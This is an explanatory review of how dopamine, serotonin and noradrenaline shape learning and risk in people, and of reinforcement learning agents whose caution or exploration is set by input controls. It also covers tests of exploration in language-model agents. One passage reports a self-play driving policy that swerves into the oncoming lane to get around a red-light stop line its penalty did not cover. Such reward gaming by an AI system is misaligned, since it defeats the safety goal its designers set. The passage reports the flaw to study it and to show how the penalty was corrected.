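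A learning rate of 1/N averages over about N outcomes, so the volunteers went from remembering three outcomes in both phases to remembering 3.3 in one and 2.8 in the other. Neither change was significant by itself, but the difference between them was (p = 0.015). So the drug changed how closely the learning rate followed the environment, rather than simply raising or lowering it. That is one level above the setting in Doya's scheme.

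The volunteers chose correctly 69% of the time on both days, and their choices were no more random on one day than on the other. On each trial, a frame recommended one of the boxes, and the volunteers had to work out from the results how reliable it was. They learned this at about the same rate on both days, even the 45 people who relied mainly on the frame.

The change was small relative to the room for improvement, though it appears specific. Cook and colleagues calculated ideal learning rates of 0.16 and 0.21 for this task, so the learning rates of people on the drug were still much too high. Changes in each person's accuracy depended far more on how much weight they gave to the frame than on their learning rates.

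In the same project, the volunteers did another learning task about three hours after taking the capsule, reported in Rostami Kandroodi, Cook and colleagues (2021), *Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity*. They picked among three symbols whose payoffs reversed halfway through. The drug had no overall effect on how well they handled the reversal. In people with better working memory, it lowered the effective learning rate, and they did better as a result. The same drug therefore widened the gap between two learning rates in one task and, in some people, lowered a single learning rate in another.

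### Gambling as a side effect of treating movement

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons and makes movement slow and stiff. Patients usually take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on agonists begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, behaviors that doctors call impulse-control disorders.

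*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years, with yearly interviews by specialists. Among the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, the estimated five-year incidence was 51.5% for those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12.4% for those who never had. Few patients had never taken one, so the second estimate is imprecise (95% interval 4.8% to 30%). The disorders were more common at higher doses and after longer treatment, and they gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists.

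Other figures are lower. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder in the Luxembourg Parkinson Cohort*, found impulse control problems in 15.4% of 253 agonist users and 6.9% of 217 non-users. They counted current cases from one questionnaire item, whereas Corvol and colleagues counted anyone who developed a disorder over five years. Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, reviewed 349 studies and found that most put the prevalence between 15% and 35%. The median for gambling alone was 3.9%. Patients also hide these problems. In one Swiss study in the review, 17% of patients reported hypersexuality, but relatives reported it in 55%.

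Nobody randomised these patients, so those who get agonists may differ from those who don't, and Parkinson's itself may also contribute. But doctors also prescribe agonists for pituitary tumours. Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders in patients with pituitary tumours*, pooled ten studies with 1,247 participants and found that agonists multiplied the odds of an impulse-control disorder by 2.39 (95% interval 1.78 to 3.21). They judged nearly all the studies to be at serious risk of confounding, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the disorders clearly also occur in people without Parkinson's.

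The pituitary data only weakly support the idea that agonists raise a general appetite for risk. Hypersexuality and punding, a compulsion to repeat pointless activities, were clearly more common with agonists. The odds ratio for gambling was 1.94, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 4.49, so agonists may have had no effect on it. Scores on a standard impulsiveness questionnaire barely differed. Compulsive shopping and sex do not obviously involve preferring a gamble to a sure thing, and a stronger pull towards reward would explain them at least as well.

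The incidence figures also don't distinguish between the dopamine theories. An agonist might make a patient give more weight to benefits than drawbacks when choosing, as Jaskir and Frank's model suggests. Or it might keep receptors active when a loss should lower dopamine, so that the patient fails to learn from losing. The second process should take time, and Corvol and colleagues did find more cases with longer treatment, independently of dose. But Wolfschlag and colleagues report that most studies found no effect of treatment duration.

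These drugs do much more than prescribers intend. A neurologist who adjusts a dose to steady a patient's walk has no particular reason to ask about their spending. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* notes that doctors recognised these disorders only several years after the newer agonists came into use, and that few patients mention them unprompted.

### The same pills, opposite results on exploration

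Research groups in London and Hamburg tested the same two drugs at the same doses in volunteers: 40 mg of propranolol, which blocks beta noradrenaline receptors, and 400 mg of amisulpride, which blocks D2 and D3 dopamine receptors. Both groups concluded that noradrenaline plays a part in random exploration, but propranolol pushed choices in opposite directions in the two studies.

In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021) divided 60 people in London into two drug groups and a placebo group. Each person saw a few sample apples from some of the trees on offer, then picked one tree. Some trees were plainly bad, and choosing one suggested that the person was ignoring value altogether.

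Computer scientists call this kind of strategy ε-greedy, in which the agent makes a fraction ε of its choices at random. With three trees and ε = 0.15, it picks the worst tree 5% of the time, however bad that tree is. Under softmax, the agent almost never picks a tree that is bad enough. People on propranolol chose the bad tree less often than people on placebo, by 0.65 of a standard deviation, and were more consistent when the same choice came up twice. Amisulpride did not have this effect, though people on it may have picked the best tree slightly more often.

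Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022) had 69 people in Hamburg harvest apples from a tree until they chose to walk to a new one (*Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*). Each harvest from a tree was smaller than the last, with a typical tree giving about 10 apples, then 8.8, 7.8, 6.9 and 6.0. The walk took 6 seconds in some orchards and 12 in others. The best policy was to leave when the next harvest would fall below 6.7 apples if the walk was short, or 5.7 if it was long.

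Here propranolol made people use information about value *less*. Amisulpride made them more sensitive to how big the last harvest was, how fast the tree ran out and how long the walk was.

The London result, that blocking noradrenaline makes choice less random, implies that noradrenaline normally adds randomness. The Hamburg result implies that it reduces randomness, as Doya's mapping predicts. Aston-Jones and Cohen's inverted U could fit either result, depending on the volunteers' starting levels of noradrenaline, but neither team measured them.

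The tasks differ too. In London, a random choice meant trying a bad tree once, with the evidence on screen, while in Hamburg it meant leaving a good tree too early or staying at a poor one too long. With 20-odd people in each group, chance may also explain some of the disagreement. Propranolol slows the heart, as Cremer and colleagues confirmed, so it may influence choices partly through its effects on the body.

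### Why one chemical rarely maps onto one trait

Part of the trouble is that "dopamine" and "noradrenaline" are too coarse to describe what these experiments change. Propranolol blocks beta receptors but leaves other noradrenaline receptors free. In the review by Wolfschlag and colleagues, pramipexole and ropinirole, which favour the D2 and D3 receptors, carry the highest risk of impulse-control disorders, while levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, has a much weaker link. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson’s Disease*, found less risk with bromocriptine, another dopamine agonist, than with pramipexole or ropinirole.

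The effect also depends on where the chemical is released. A later mouse experiment, *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting*, used the same nose-poke task but sent light to two regions at the front of the brain. Releasing serotonin in the orbitofrontal cortex was highly effective at prolonging the wait, while releasing it in the medial prefrontal cortex had a different effect. A drug that raises serotonin everywhere combines these effects.

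The effect of stimulation also depends on the state of the circuit. In the OIST group's earlier work, stimulation did nothing early in a wait and worked best around the time the mouse was deciding whether to give up. This also counts against the idea that serotonin simply changes how fast time seems to pass.

Many researchers think that performance also follows an inverted U as dopamine rises, so the same dose could help one person and impair another. Suppose performance is 1 − (d − 0.5)², where d is a person's dopamine level, and a drug adds 0.4 to everyone's level. Someone who starts at 0.2 improves from 0.91 to 0.99, someone who starts at 0.3 stays at 0.96, and someone who starts at 0.5 falls from 1 to 0.84. The average effect could be close to zero even though the drug changed most people's performance. Anyone using the drug to control performance would need to know a person's starting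 level just to tell whether the dose would help or hurt.

In *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of dependence in 94 healthy adults. Each person first did a learning task without any drug, then repeated it once on 20 mg of methamphetamine and once on placebo. They had to learn which symbols were worth a gamble of 10 points, and the odds changed every 30 to 35 trials.

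Overall, the drug made no clear difference to scores. People in the lower half at the first session scored 523 points on the drug and 444 on placebo, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Their accuracy in the later trials after each change in the odds rose significantly, from 69% to 74%. The upper half scored 951 on the drug and 960 on placebo.

These results fit the rising side of an inverted U but don't show the fall. The better performers were already right 91% of the time in those later trials, so they had little room to improve, and they did not get worse. Kirschner and colleagues also didn't measure anyone's dopamine. Rostami Kandroodi and colleagues found the opposite dependence on baseline. Methylphenidate helped people with *better* working memory, which they treat as a sign that the brain makes more dopamine. They reason that a drug that blocks the removal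 of dopamine can only help if there is dopamine to remove. That makes sense for methylphenidate, but it means that "baseline" doesn't mean the same thing in all these studies.

Finally, the systems interact. Methylphenidate changes two of them at once, and Cook and colleagues can't say which one altered learning. The review *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* calls this a "many-to-one" mapping from neuromodulators to tasks. One neuromodulator can also serve many tasks. In recordings cited by Miyazaki and colleagues, about 90% of identified serotonin neurons were active while animals waited for a reward. This is good evidence that serotonin has a role in patience, but in other recordings serotonin neurons responded to rewards, punishments and the average rate of reward.

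### Can a setting be real if its effect depends on the task?

Defenders of the theory can fairly reply to much of this that a metaparameter isn't a behaviour, so we shouldn't expect it to have the same visible effect in every task. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes an agent give up a reward of 20 now for a reward of 100 after 20 steps. It doesn't change the agent's choice if both rewards are available now, or if the later one is only 21. An experimenter who used either of those tests would wrongly report that the discount factor has no effect on patience.

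In the Bayesian model of waiting, one internal change likewise has large effects when the timing is uncertain and small effects when it is not. Several of the failures above might follow the same pattern. If noradrenaline controls something more specific than "randomness", the London and Hamburg results might both be right.

Defenders can use this reply to rescue any theory unless they say in advance where the effect should appear and where it should vanish. Miyazaki and colleagues did some of this. They noticed that an earlier experiment with variable delays had produced a bigger effect, guessed that uncertain timing was the cause, and then confirmed it. But they added the dependence on reward probability to their model after seeing the data, and results from the lever task later contradicted the obvious extension. Serotonin may still set some single quantity, but no one has yet identified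 one that predicts both the waiting and the pressing.

Measuring the chemicals directly should help, because most of these experiments recorded only behaviour and researchers had to infer how the intervention produced it. Dayan's group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics is analysing recordings of several neuromodulators in mice doing the same task. It also works with Read Montague at Virginia Tech, who measures neuromodulators in people during surgery to implant brain electrodes. Such recordings could show whether raising one neuromodulator also changes the others. If it does, many of these experiments changed more than one neuromodulator.

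## Can a few numbers steer a trained reinforcement learning agent while it runs?

A few numbers can steer a trained agent while it runs if the agent received them as inputs while it was learning. Engineers can also change one number in a program and leave everything else alone, whereas the propranolol used in drug experiments also slows the heart. It is still uncertain whether the number will do what its label suggests.

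### Simulated chemicals

*A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling* (Krichmar, 2013) describes a small wheeled robot with simulated dopamine and serotonin. The robot spent four minutes in a dark pen with an object in the middle, and halfway through, the lights came on for ten seconds. Light raised serotonin, which made the robot follow the walls or look for its docking station. Finding an object raised dopamine, which made it cross the open floor or approach the object.

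Krichmar varied how long each chemical lingered. When both had a time constant of 50 steps, or about 50 seconds, the robot hid after the flash, but 100 seconds later it was spending more than half its time exploring. When serotonin's time constant was raised to 150 steps, the robot kept to the walls and the dock until the trial ended. When it was cut to 1 step, the robot soon went exploring again. Krichmar ran each setting only five times, and the results mostly follow from the wiring, because the chemicals only determined which of four ready-made routines ran.

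In *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, Tsuda, Pate and colleagues (2021) trained networks to respond to an input in one way normally and in another when a constant multiplied all the connection weights, so the networks learned what the signal meant. This is a change of gain, as in the mouse whisker experiment. Some networks were trained with factors of 1 and 9, and factors in between then produced intermediate outputs. But the factor that moved a network's output halfway between the two trained responses ranged from 2.1 to 6.5 across 29 networks trained in the same way. A factor of 4 would move some networks more than halfway and others less, so each network would need its own calibration.

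### Policies that take a setting as an input

Fumarola and Ruan trace their approach partly to universal value function approximators, a 2015 method that gives a network a goal as an extra input so that it can estimate values for many goals. The extra input can also be a metaparameter. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on 57 Atari games with 32 pairs of settings. Each pair combined a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999 with a weight on a novelty bonus that produces directed exploration.

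Raising the discount factor of an ordinary trained agent may do nothing until the agent relearns its value estimates. Agent57 avoids this by learning value estimates for 32 pairs of discount factor and curiosity strength, so switching pairs changes its behaviour at once. A controller chose a pair for each episode based on recent scores, and the agent became the first to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. Agent57 is less suitable for adjusting dispositions separately, because its pairs combine strong curiosity with short horizons. The network also receives each pair as an index, so it has no settings between the 32 pairs.

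An agent's risk tolerance can also be an input. One common risk measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes. Suppose a short route earns 10 nine times out of ten and −10 otherwise, while a long route always earns 7. The short route averages 8 over all outcomes, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. But it averages only 2 over the worst quarter of outcomes, so an agent that judges routes by that quarter takes the long one. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) used this measure for simulated driving policies whose risk level users could adjust after deployment.

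Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, trained a single robot policy on many risk levels and tested it in 50 new simulated environments. With sparse sensors, it averaged 0.19 collisions per episode when it chose actions based on only the worst quarter of outcomes, and 0.29, 0.42 and 0.55 when it used the worst half, the worst three quarters and all outcomes. With a narrow field of view, the averages were 0.67, 0.59, 0.81 and 1.15, so the most cautious setting did not produce the fewest collisions.

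The choice of input also mattered. Choi and colleagues tested another policy whose input was the size of the collision penalty. Doubling the penalty reduced collisions from 1.23 to 0.81 with sparse sensors, but only from 1.60 to 1.58 with the narrow view. They then ran the risk-conditioned policy on a real robot along a 53.7-metre office course. It had no collisions at the most cautious setting and one at a bolder setting, but two runs per setting are only weak evidence of a difference.

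### Thirty-six settings, but no dial

Fumarola and Ruan's *Mood Swings* has a more direct link to neuromodulators. Its agent has two parts, an actor (the policy) and a critic, which estimates the value V of each state. Three numbers change how they learn. The first, P, sets a penalty for being near a hazard:

r′ = r − Pρ

Here ρ = 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the nearest dangerous ghost in a maze game like Pac-Man. With P = 1, a step that ends one cell from a ghost costs half as much as a pellet earns. The critic computes the prediction error δ from r′ as usual. The second number, D, stands for dopamine and multiplies δ. The third, E, rewards the actor for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The last two act in the actor's update:

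change in actor's weights ∝ Dδ∇log π(a) + E∇H

The first term makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and the second makes the policy more random. P and E together stand for serotonin.

The study, whose full text by Fumarola and Ruan also circulates under the title *Mood Manifolds*, tried four values of D and three each of E and P. These are some of the 36 combinations:

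| Setting | D, E, P | Return | Collisions | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1, 0, 0 | 134 | 2.1% | 0.52 |
| High dopamine | 4, 0, 0 | 155 | 4.2% | 0.48 |
| High serotonin | 1, 0.05, 1 | 124 | 0.7% | 0.86 |
| Mixed | 4, 0.05, 1 | 142 | 1.8% | 0.66 |

Across all 36 settings, higher returns came with more collisions (a rank correlation of 0.91). The two serotonin numbers had separate effects. The hazard penalty alone cut collisions to 0.7% and barely changed entropy, while the entropy bonus alone raised entropy to 0.83 and left collisions at 2.5%.

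The dopamine result is odd because the update rule gives no obvious reason for collisions to double. Fumarola and Ruan used Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so multiplying every gradient by four should nearly cancel out. It also should not change the values the critic settles on, because four times an average error of zero is still zero. Gradient clipping, which caps very large updates, could leave some effect.

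A larger problem with calling these numbers a control surface is that each setting was tested by training new agents. For each setting, five networks with different random seeds were trained from fresh weights for 50,000 episodes each. The smooth curve between caution and boldness therefore comes from 180 differently trained agents. The same settings had similar effects in MiniHack, a dungeon game with lava and spikes, but that is also evidence about training, not about adjusting a finished agent.

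Yet *Mood Swings* claims that an operator can switch one agent's behaviour by changing three numbers, without updating its weights. The paper's demonstration takes an agent trained at the high-dopamine setting and switches it to the high-serotonin setting 100 steps into an evaluation episode. The agent's entropy and its distance from ghosts then rise within tens of steps.

The algorithm cannot do this, because its actor never receives the three numbers. Raising P from 0 to 1 lowers r′ and therefore δ, but that affects the agent's choices only through a later weight update. Learning could eventually produce the change, but the agent updates only once every 20 steps, so it gets very few updates in tens of steps. The figure's caption describes its traces as "illustrative".

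A later version made one of the settings work on a trained agent. *Knobs of the Mind* (Fumarola and Ruan, 2025), a set of slides for a machine learning conference, divides the frozen actor's scores by a temperature equal to e raised to the power of the exploration setting. A setting of −2 gives a temperature of about 0.14, and 2 gives about 7.4. The dopamine and risk settings still act only through the critic's updates, and the slides set the critic's learning rate to zero after training. The abstract for the demonstration (Ruan, Fumarola and Torres, *Knobs of the Mind*) presents all three settings as working on frozen weights, even in a robot dog, but the equations in the slides support that only for the exploration setting.

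### Giving the numbers to the policy

In the *Mood Manifolds* paper that contains the proof about frozen policies, Fumarola and Ruan take the obvious way out and make the numbers an input. The control vector, or mood, is m = (g, k, τ). The reward gain g multiplies rewards, the cost gain k multiplies costs such as collisions, and τ sets the temperature. For each m, the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of

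g × reward − k × cost + τ × entropy

A small network turns m into a scale and a shift for every unit in the last two hidden layers of the policy. This technique, feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), lets the mood amplify or suppress what those units detect, so the same ghost can affect the decision more or less. At the output, the policy divides its scores by a temperature that rises with τ.

The critic also has two parts, one for future reward and one for future cost. Suppose a short path has a future reward of 10 and a future cost of 4, and a long path has 7 and 1. In a reward-seeking mood with g = 2 and k = 0.25, the short path is worth 19 and the long one 13.75. In a cautious mood with g = 1 and k = 2, they are worth 2 and 5, so the agent prefers the long path. A single critic would have to fit all these combined values. With two parts, the agent can learn about reward and cost separately,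 although both estimates still depend on m because the agent's mood affects where it goes next.

Training runs as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a mood and keeps it until the episode ends. The reward gain ranges from 0.5 to 3, the cost gain from 0.05 to 3, and τ from 0 to 1. One episode in five uses one of four named moods.
2. The agent plays, receiving m along with each observation.
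3. The critics compute how much better or worse each action turned out than they expected, separately for reward and cost.
4. The program adds the two results, weighted by g and −k, and makes actions with a positive total more likely. The learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far one update can move the policy.
5. An extra term discourages abrupt changes in behaviour between similar moods, and also discourages the policy from behaving the same way in all of them.

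After 50 million steps in the maze, or 100 million in MiniHack, the weights freeze and only m can change.

### Which parts mattered

Fumarola and Ruan built a version in which, much as in *Mood Swings*, the mood affected the training loss but never reached the policy. When they swept the mood in one frozen agent of this kind, its results stayed in a single cluster.

The main measure for comparing agents was hypervolume. On a chart of return against safety, this is the area containing every combination that at least one of the agent's settings matches or beats on both measures. The loss-only agent scored 0.39, barely above the 0.36 for ordinary PPO, while an agent with only an adjustable temperature scored 0.51. The next table shows the results of adding the other parts one at a time, with 12 random seeds for each version. Sensitivity measures how much action probabilities shift after a small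 change in m, and a collapsed seed is one that behaves almost identically in every mood.

| Version | Hypervolume | Sensitivity | Collapsed seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood as an extra observation | 0.72 | 0.13 | 3 of 12 |
| FiLM layers | 0.80 | 0.21 | 1 of 12 |
| Plus separate critics | 0.86 | 0.24 | 1 of 12 |
| Plus temperature control | 0.88 | 0.31 | 1 of 12 |
| Plus smoothness and separation | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0 of 12 |

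Most of the improvement comes from simply giving the policy the mood, though FiLM and separate critics help further. The difference between three collapsed seeds and none could be chance. But even one collapse in twelve is a practical concern, because the agent might still play well, and the operator would not notice that the dial had no effect until they needed it.

Hypervolume can fail to measure whether an agent responds to the preferences it is given. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) compared policies that received a set of preferences with policies that did not. In a team battle game, ordinary PPO, which received no preferences, had a hypervolume of 1.33, while the adjustable agent had 0.37, because PPO played better. They recommend checking separately for each objective whether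 giving it a higher weight produces more of it. In Tetris, the correlations between weight and result were between 0.70 and 0.87 for all three objectives. In Snake, one correlation was −0.66, so raising that weight tended to produce less of its objective.

Fumarola and Ruan have better evidence than hypervolume. They tested 96 moods outside the named set, in new mazes, and predicted the results by interpolating between neighbouring points on a grid. The average error was 0.049 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.108 when the agent received the mood only as an extra observation. But training drew moods continuously from the same ranges, so the agent had already practised with settings close to most of the 96. The test supports smooth interpolation but gives no reason to trust a cost gain of 10.

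They also trained 64 specialist agents, one for each point on a grid of moods. Switching between neighbouring specialists made action probabilities jump about five times as much as crossing the same boundary with the single policy (0.41 against 0.08). The single policy needed only 0.7% more parameters than an agent without a mood input.

### What the named settings do

Fumarola and Ruan report six moods for the maze. The fifth column, the reward gain divided by the cost gain, helps explain the results:

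| Mood | g | k | τ | g/k | Return | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 8 | 167 | 5.8% |
| Exploratory | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 148 | 3.1% |
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 141 | 2.4% |
| High reward, high caution | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 158 | 1.6% |
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 132 | 0.9% |
| Low reward, high caution | 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 96 | 0.4% |

Moving from the seeking setting to the cautious one lowers return by 35 points, about a fifth, and removes about five sixths of the collisions. An operator would want this effect, and the agent achieves it with the same weights. But the move changes all three control numbers at once, so an operator can't learn from it which one to adjust.

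Only one pair of rows differs in a single setting. Going from cautious to "high reward, high caution" doubles the reward gain, which raises the return from 132 to 158 and the collision rate from 0.9% to 1.6%. Going from seeking to "high reward, high caution" changes mainly the cost gain, which rises eightfold, while τ rises by only 0.1. Collisions fall from 5.8% to 1.6%, and the return drops by only 9 points. An operator who wants more safety would therefore do better to raise the cost gain first and leave the reward gain high.

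Collisions rise steadily with g/k, so risk depends largely on the ratio of the two gains. Their size also seems to matter. Neutral and "high reward, high caution" have the same ratio, but the second has a higher return and fewer collisions, so neutral is the worse default. The formula suggests that this is because doubling both gains leaves the trade-off between reward and cost unchanged but halves the relative weight of the entropy bonus. Even with τ at 0.3, that weight is 0.3/2 = 0.15, compared with 0.2 in the neutral mood. The neutral agent probably performs worse because it acts more randomly.

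The cost gain, k, scales a cost for being near a ghost as well as the cost of a collision. The cautious mood earns 9 points less per episode than neutral and avoids 1.5 collisions per hundred episodes. Each collision has a cost of 1, so at k = 2 the avoided collisions are worth 0.03 points per episode. The agent also incurs a small cost for every step within three cells of a ghost, about 0.033 at a distance of one cell. At the same gain, ignoring discounting, it would need to avoid about 135 steps at that distance per episode to justify losing 9 points. If the trade is sensible, most of the caution therefore comes from this nearness cost, which the designers chose.

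### Switching in the middle of an episode

The robot in the hallway needs to become careful as soon as the child appears, without waiting for its next job. Fumarola and Ruan tested this kind of mid-task change by raising an alarm when the cost critic's estimate rose far above its usual level. A controller then moved the mood from (2, 0.25, 0.2) to (1, 2, 0.4) over ten steps.

In the maze, the switch cut the chance of a collision after the alarm from 6.1% to 1.7%, and the median distance to the nearest active ghost rose from 2.4 to 5.8 cells. In MiniHack, deaths from lava and monsters after the alarm fell from 8.4% to 2.3%, but the agent lost 9.6% of the remaining reward. In the 100 steps after a maze alarm, the loss-only agent's cost rate was 0.061, close to ordinary PPO's 0.064, while the adjustable agent's was 0.017.

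This is the strongest result in the paper. In training, the mood never changed within an episode, so the cautious behaviour had to work in positions that a bold agent had got itself into. De las Heras Molins and colleagues saw something similar in a single illustrative game of Tetris, when they changed an agent's preferences halfway through from dropping pieces quickly and scoring combinations to rotating pieces. After a short lag, which they attribute to the network's memory, the agent rotated pieces much more.

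The maze experiment does not show which change protected the agent, because the switch both divides g/k by 16 and doubles τ. Fumarola and Ruan also did not compare the switch with a simple emergency rule, such as moving away from the nearest ghost. Such a rule might work as well in a maze, though it would be harder to write for a house.

### Freezing, dithering and shortcuts

If the cost gain is very high, the agent may stop moving. Suppose each step down a corridor brings an expected reward of 0.05 and an expected cost of 0.02, while waiting brings a reward of −0.01 and no cost. With both gains at 1, moving is worth 0.03 and waiting −0.01, so the agent moves. With a reward gain of g = 0.5 and a cost gain of k = 3, moving is worth −0.035 and waiting −0.005, so the agent waits. Fumarola and Ruan found that the agent avoids collisions but gets nothing done when the critic assigns some danger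 to almost every nearby state.

A small change in k can also cause a large jump in behavior. For example, an agent might have three plans: a reckless one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, a compromise with 4 and 5, and staying put with 0 and 0. With g = 1, the agent prefers the reckless plan when k is below 1 and stays put when k is above 1. It never chooses the compromise, because k would have to be above 1.2 for the compromise to beat the reckless plan and below 0.8 for it to beat staying put. An operator may therefore have no setting that makes the agent only slightly more careful. Fumarola and Ruan acknowledge that a weighted sum can miss compromises of this kind.

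High temperature causes dithering, which Fumarola and Ruan noticed mostly in narrow passages. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent picks the best action 87% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 51% at a temperature of 2. If a lava corridor requires ten correct moves in a row, the agent's chance of getting through is about 24% at the lower temperature and 0.1% at the higher one. Moderate randomness helped the agents find distant goals, but the same setting is dangerous where every move must be correct.

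A high reward gain with a low cost gain leads the agent to take unsafe shortcuts, as in the seeking mood. The dial is working as designed in this case, so Fumarola and Ruan propose restricting it. Before deployment, an engineer would test a grid of settings, mark the regions where cost rises faster than a monitor can react, and limit the range of m and how fast it can change.

### Beyond mazes and known costs

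Fumarola and Ruan ran a small pilot on two simulated robot tasks with continuous movement. Their agent had hypervolumes of 0.78 and 0.68, compared with 0.69 and 0.60 when the mood was an extra observation. These results are encouraging, but they did not test mid-episode switching or report what each number in the mood did.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained simulated humanoid robots to walk with five adjustable preferences: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They compared a single critic for the combined reward with separate critics, as in *Mood Manifolds*. In one software framework, separate critics cut the unintended effect on other preferences from 0.285 to 0.108, but the intended effect also fell, from 0.454 to 0.232, and the walking score fell from 0.76 to 0.41. In the other framework, the unintended effect fell from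 0.40 to 0.35 and the intended effect hardly changed.

So separate critics make a dial more specific, but sometimes with a serious drawback. Even in the second framework's better result, changing one preference moved each of the others about 70% as much as its own target, on average. Part of this effect arises because the five weights must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest. The maze agent's gains don't have to add up to a fixed total.

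Researchers in autonomous driving have used the same idea on a much larger scale. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes Gigaflow, a system in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. Each car has its own reward coefficients, so one policy can drive cautiously or assertively on demand. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), this works well but took ten days of training and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Designers must also choose a range of coefficients to train on instead of a single reward.

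The maze agent has no control for patience, because *Mood Manifolds* keeps the discount factor at 0.99 throughout. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) tries to add an objective to a trained policy, using a small set of recorded episodes scored for the new behaviour. A person or another system also has to set the controls. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second network does this for a frozen walking policy.

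Outside a game, the hardest requirement to meet may be a cost function that measures the right thing. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with inputs that set the penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. They confirmed that different settings produced different driving styles. When they tested the policies in another simulator, they set every reward coefficient to the highest value used in training, which should have made the policies drive as lawfully as the inputs allowed.

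One of the policies still ran red lights. In about 16% of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car swerved into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line. The training simulator penalised a car for crossing the line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. A higher penalty would have increased the incentive to swerve around the line rather than cross it. The remedy was to correct the penalty, for example by extending the line across the road, and retrain the policy.

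## What makes a language model agent explore more?

Language model agents rarely have a trained input for exploration like the one in the maze agent's mood. Most choose their tokens by sampling, though, so they do have a temperature. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied but does not always make the agent try more of its options. Asking the model to reason before it chooses has a more consistent effect, as does applying the randomness to whole actions instead of tokens.

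### Slot machines and regret

The standard test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit. In each round the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward, so an agent that settles on one too early may never find the best. To test a language model, researchers put its past choices and rewards in the prompt and ask it to choose again.

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. Each round adds the difference between the best arm's average reward and that of the arm the agent chose. In one common version of the task, the arms are five buttons that each give a reward of 1 or nothing. The best button gives a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%, so each wrong press adds 0.2 to the regret. Over 500 rounds, an agent that never presses the best button has a regret of 100, and one that presses at random has about 80.

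In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this task with 32 prompt designs. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt combined a hint to explore, a summary of each button's rewards so far, and a request to reason before answering. In more than 60% of runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button early and never returned to it, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the measure because it detects agents that have stopped exploring.

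### Telling random from directed exploration

Regret shows how well an agent did but not how it explored. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, therefore fitted a formula to the choices of people and language models in the same two bandit tasks. The probability of choosing arm k is proportional to

exp(β[Q + φS + ρR])

where Q is the estimated value of the arm, S is the uncertainty of that estimate, and R is 1 if the agent chose the same arm last time and 0 otherwise. A low β means more random exploration, a high φ means more directed exploration, and a high ρ means a habit of repeating choices.

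In the simpler task, which has two arms and lasts ten rounds, S starts at 10 and falls to about 3.0 after one try and 2.2 after two. The values fitted to people were β = 0.44 and φ = 1.08. Suppose someone has tried the first arm twice and values it at 10, but has never tried the second and values it at 0. If we ignore habit, the uncertainty bonus raises the first arm's value to about 12.3 and the second's to about 10.8, so the person tries the second arm about a third of the time. With φ at 0, they would try it about 1% of the time.

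An agent with no uncertainty bonus could also try the second arm a third of the time if its β were only 0.07. But it would keep doing so even after learning that the arm really was 10 points worse, whereas the person's bonus shrinks as they learn.

Zhang and colleagues ran each model with little or no reasoning, then increased its reasoning by asking it to think out loud or by changing its built-in thinking mode. The second task had four arms whose rewards drifted over 300 rounds.

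| Model | Fitted φ, two arms | Regret, two arms | Regret, four arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.26 → 0.11 | 13.5 → 12.7 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
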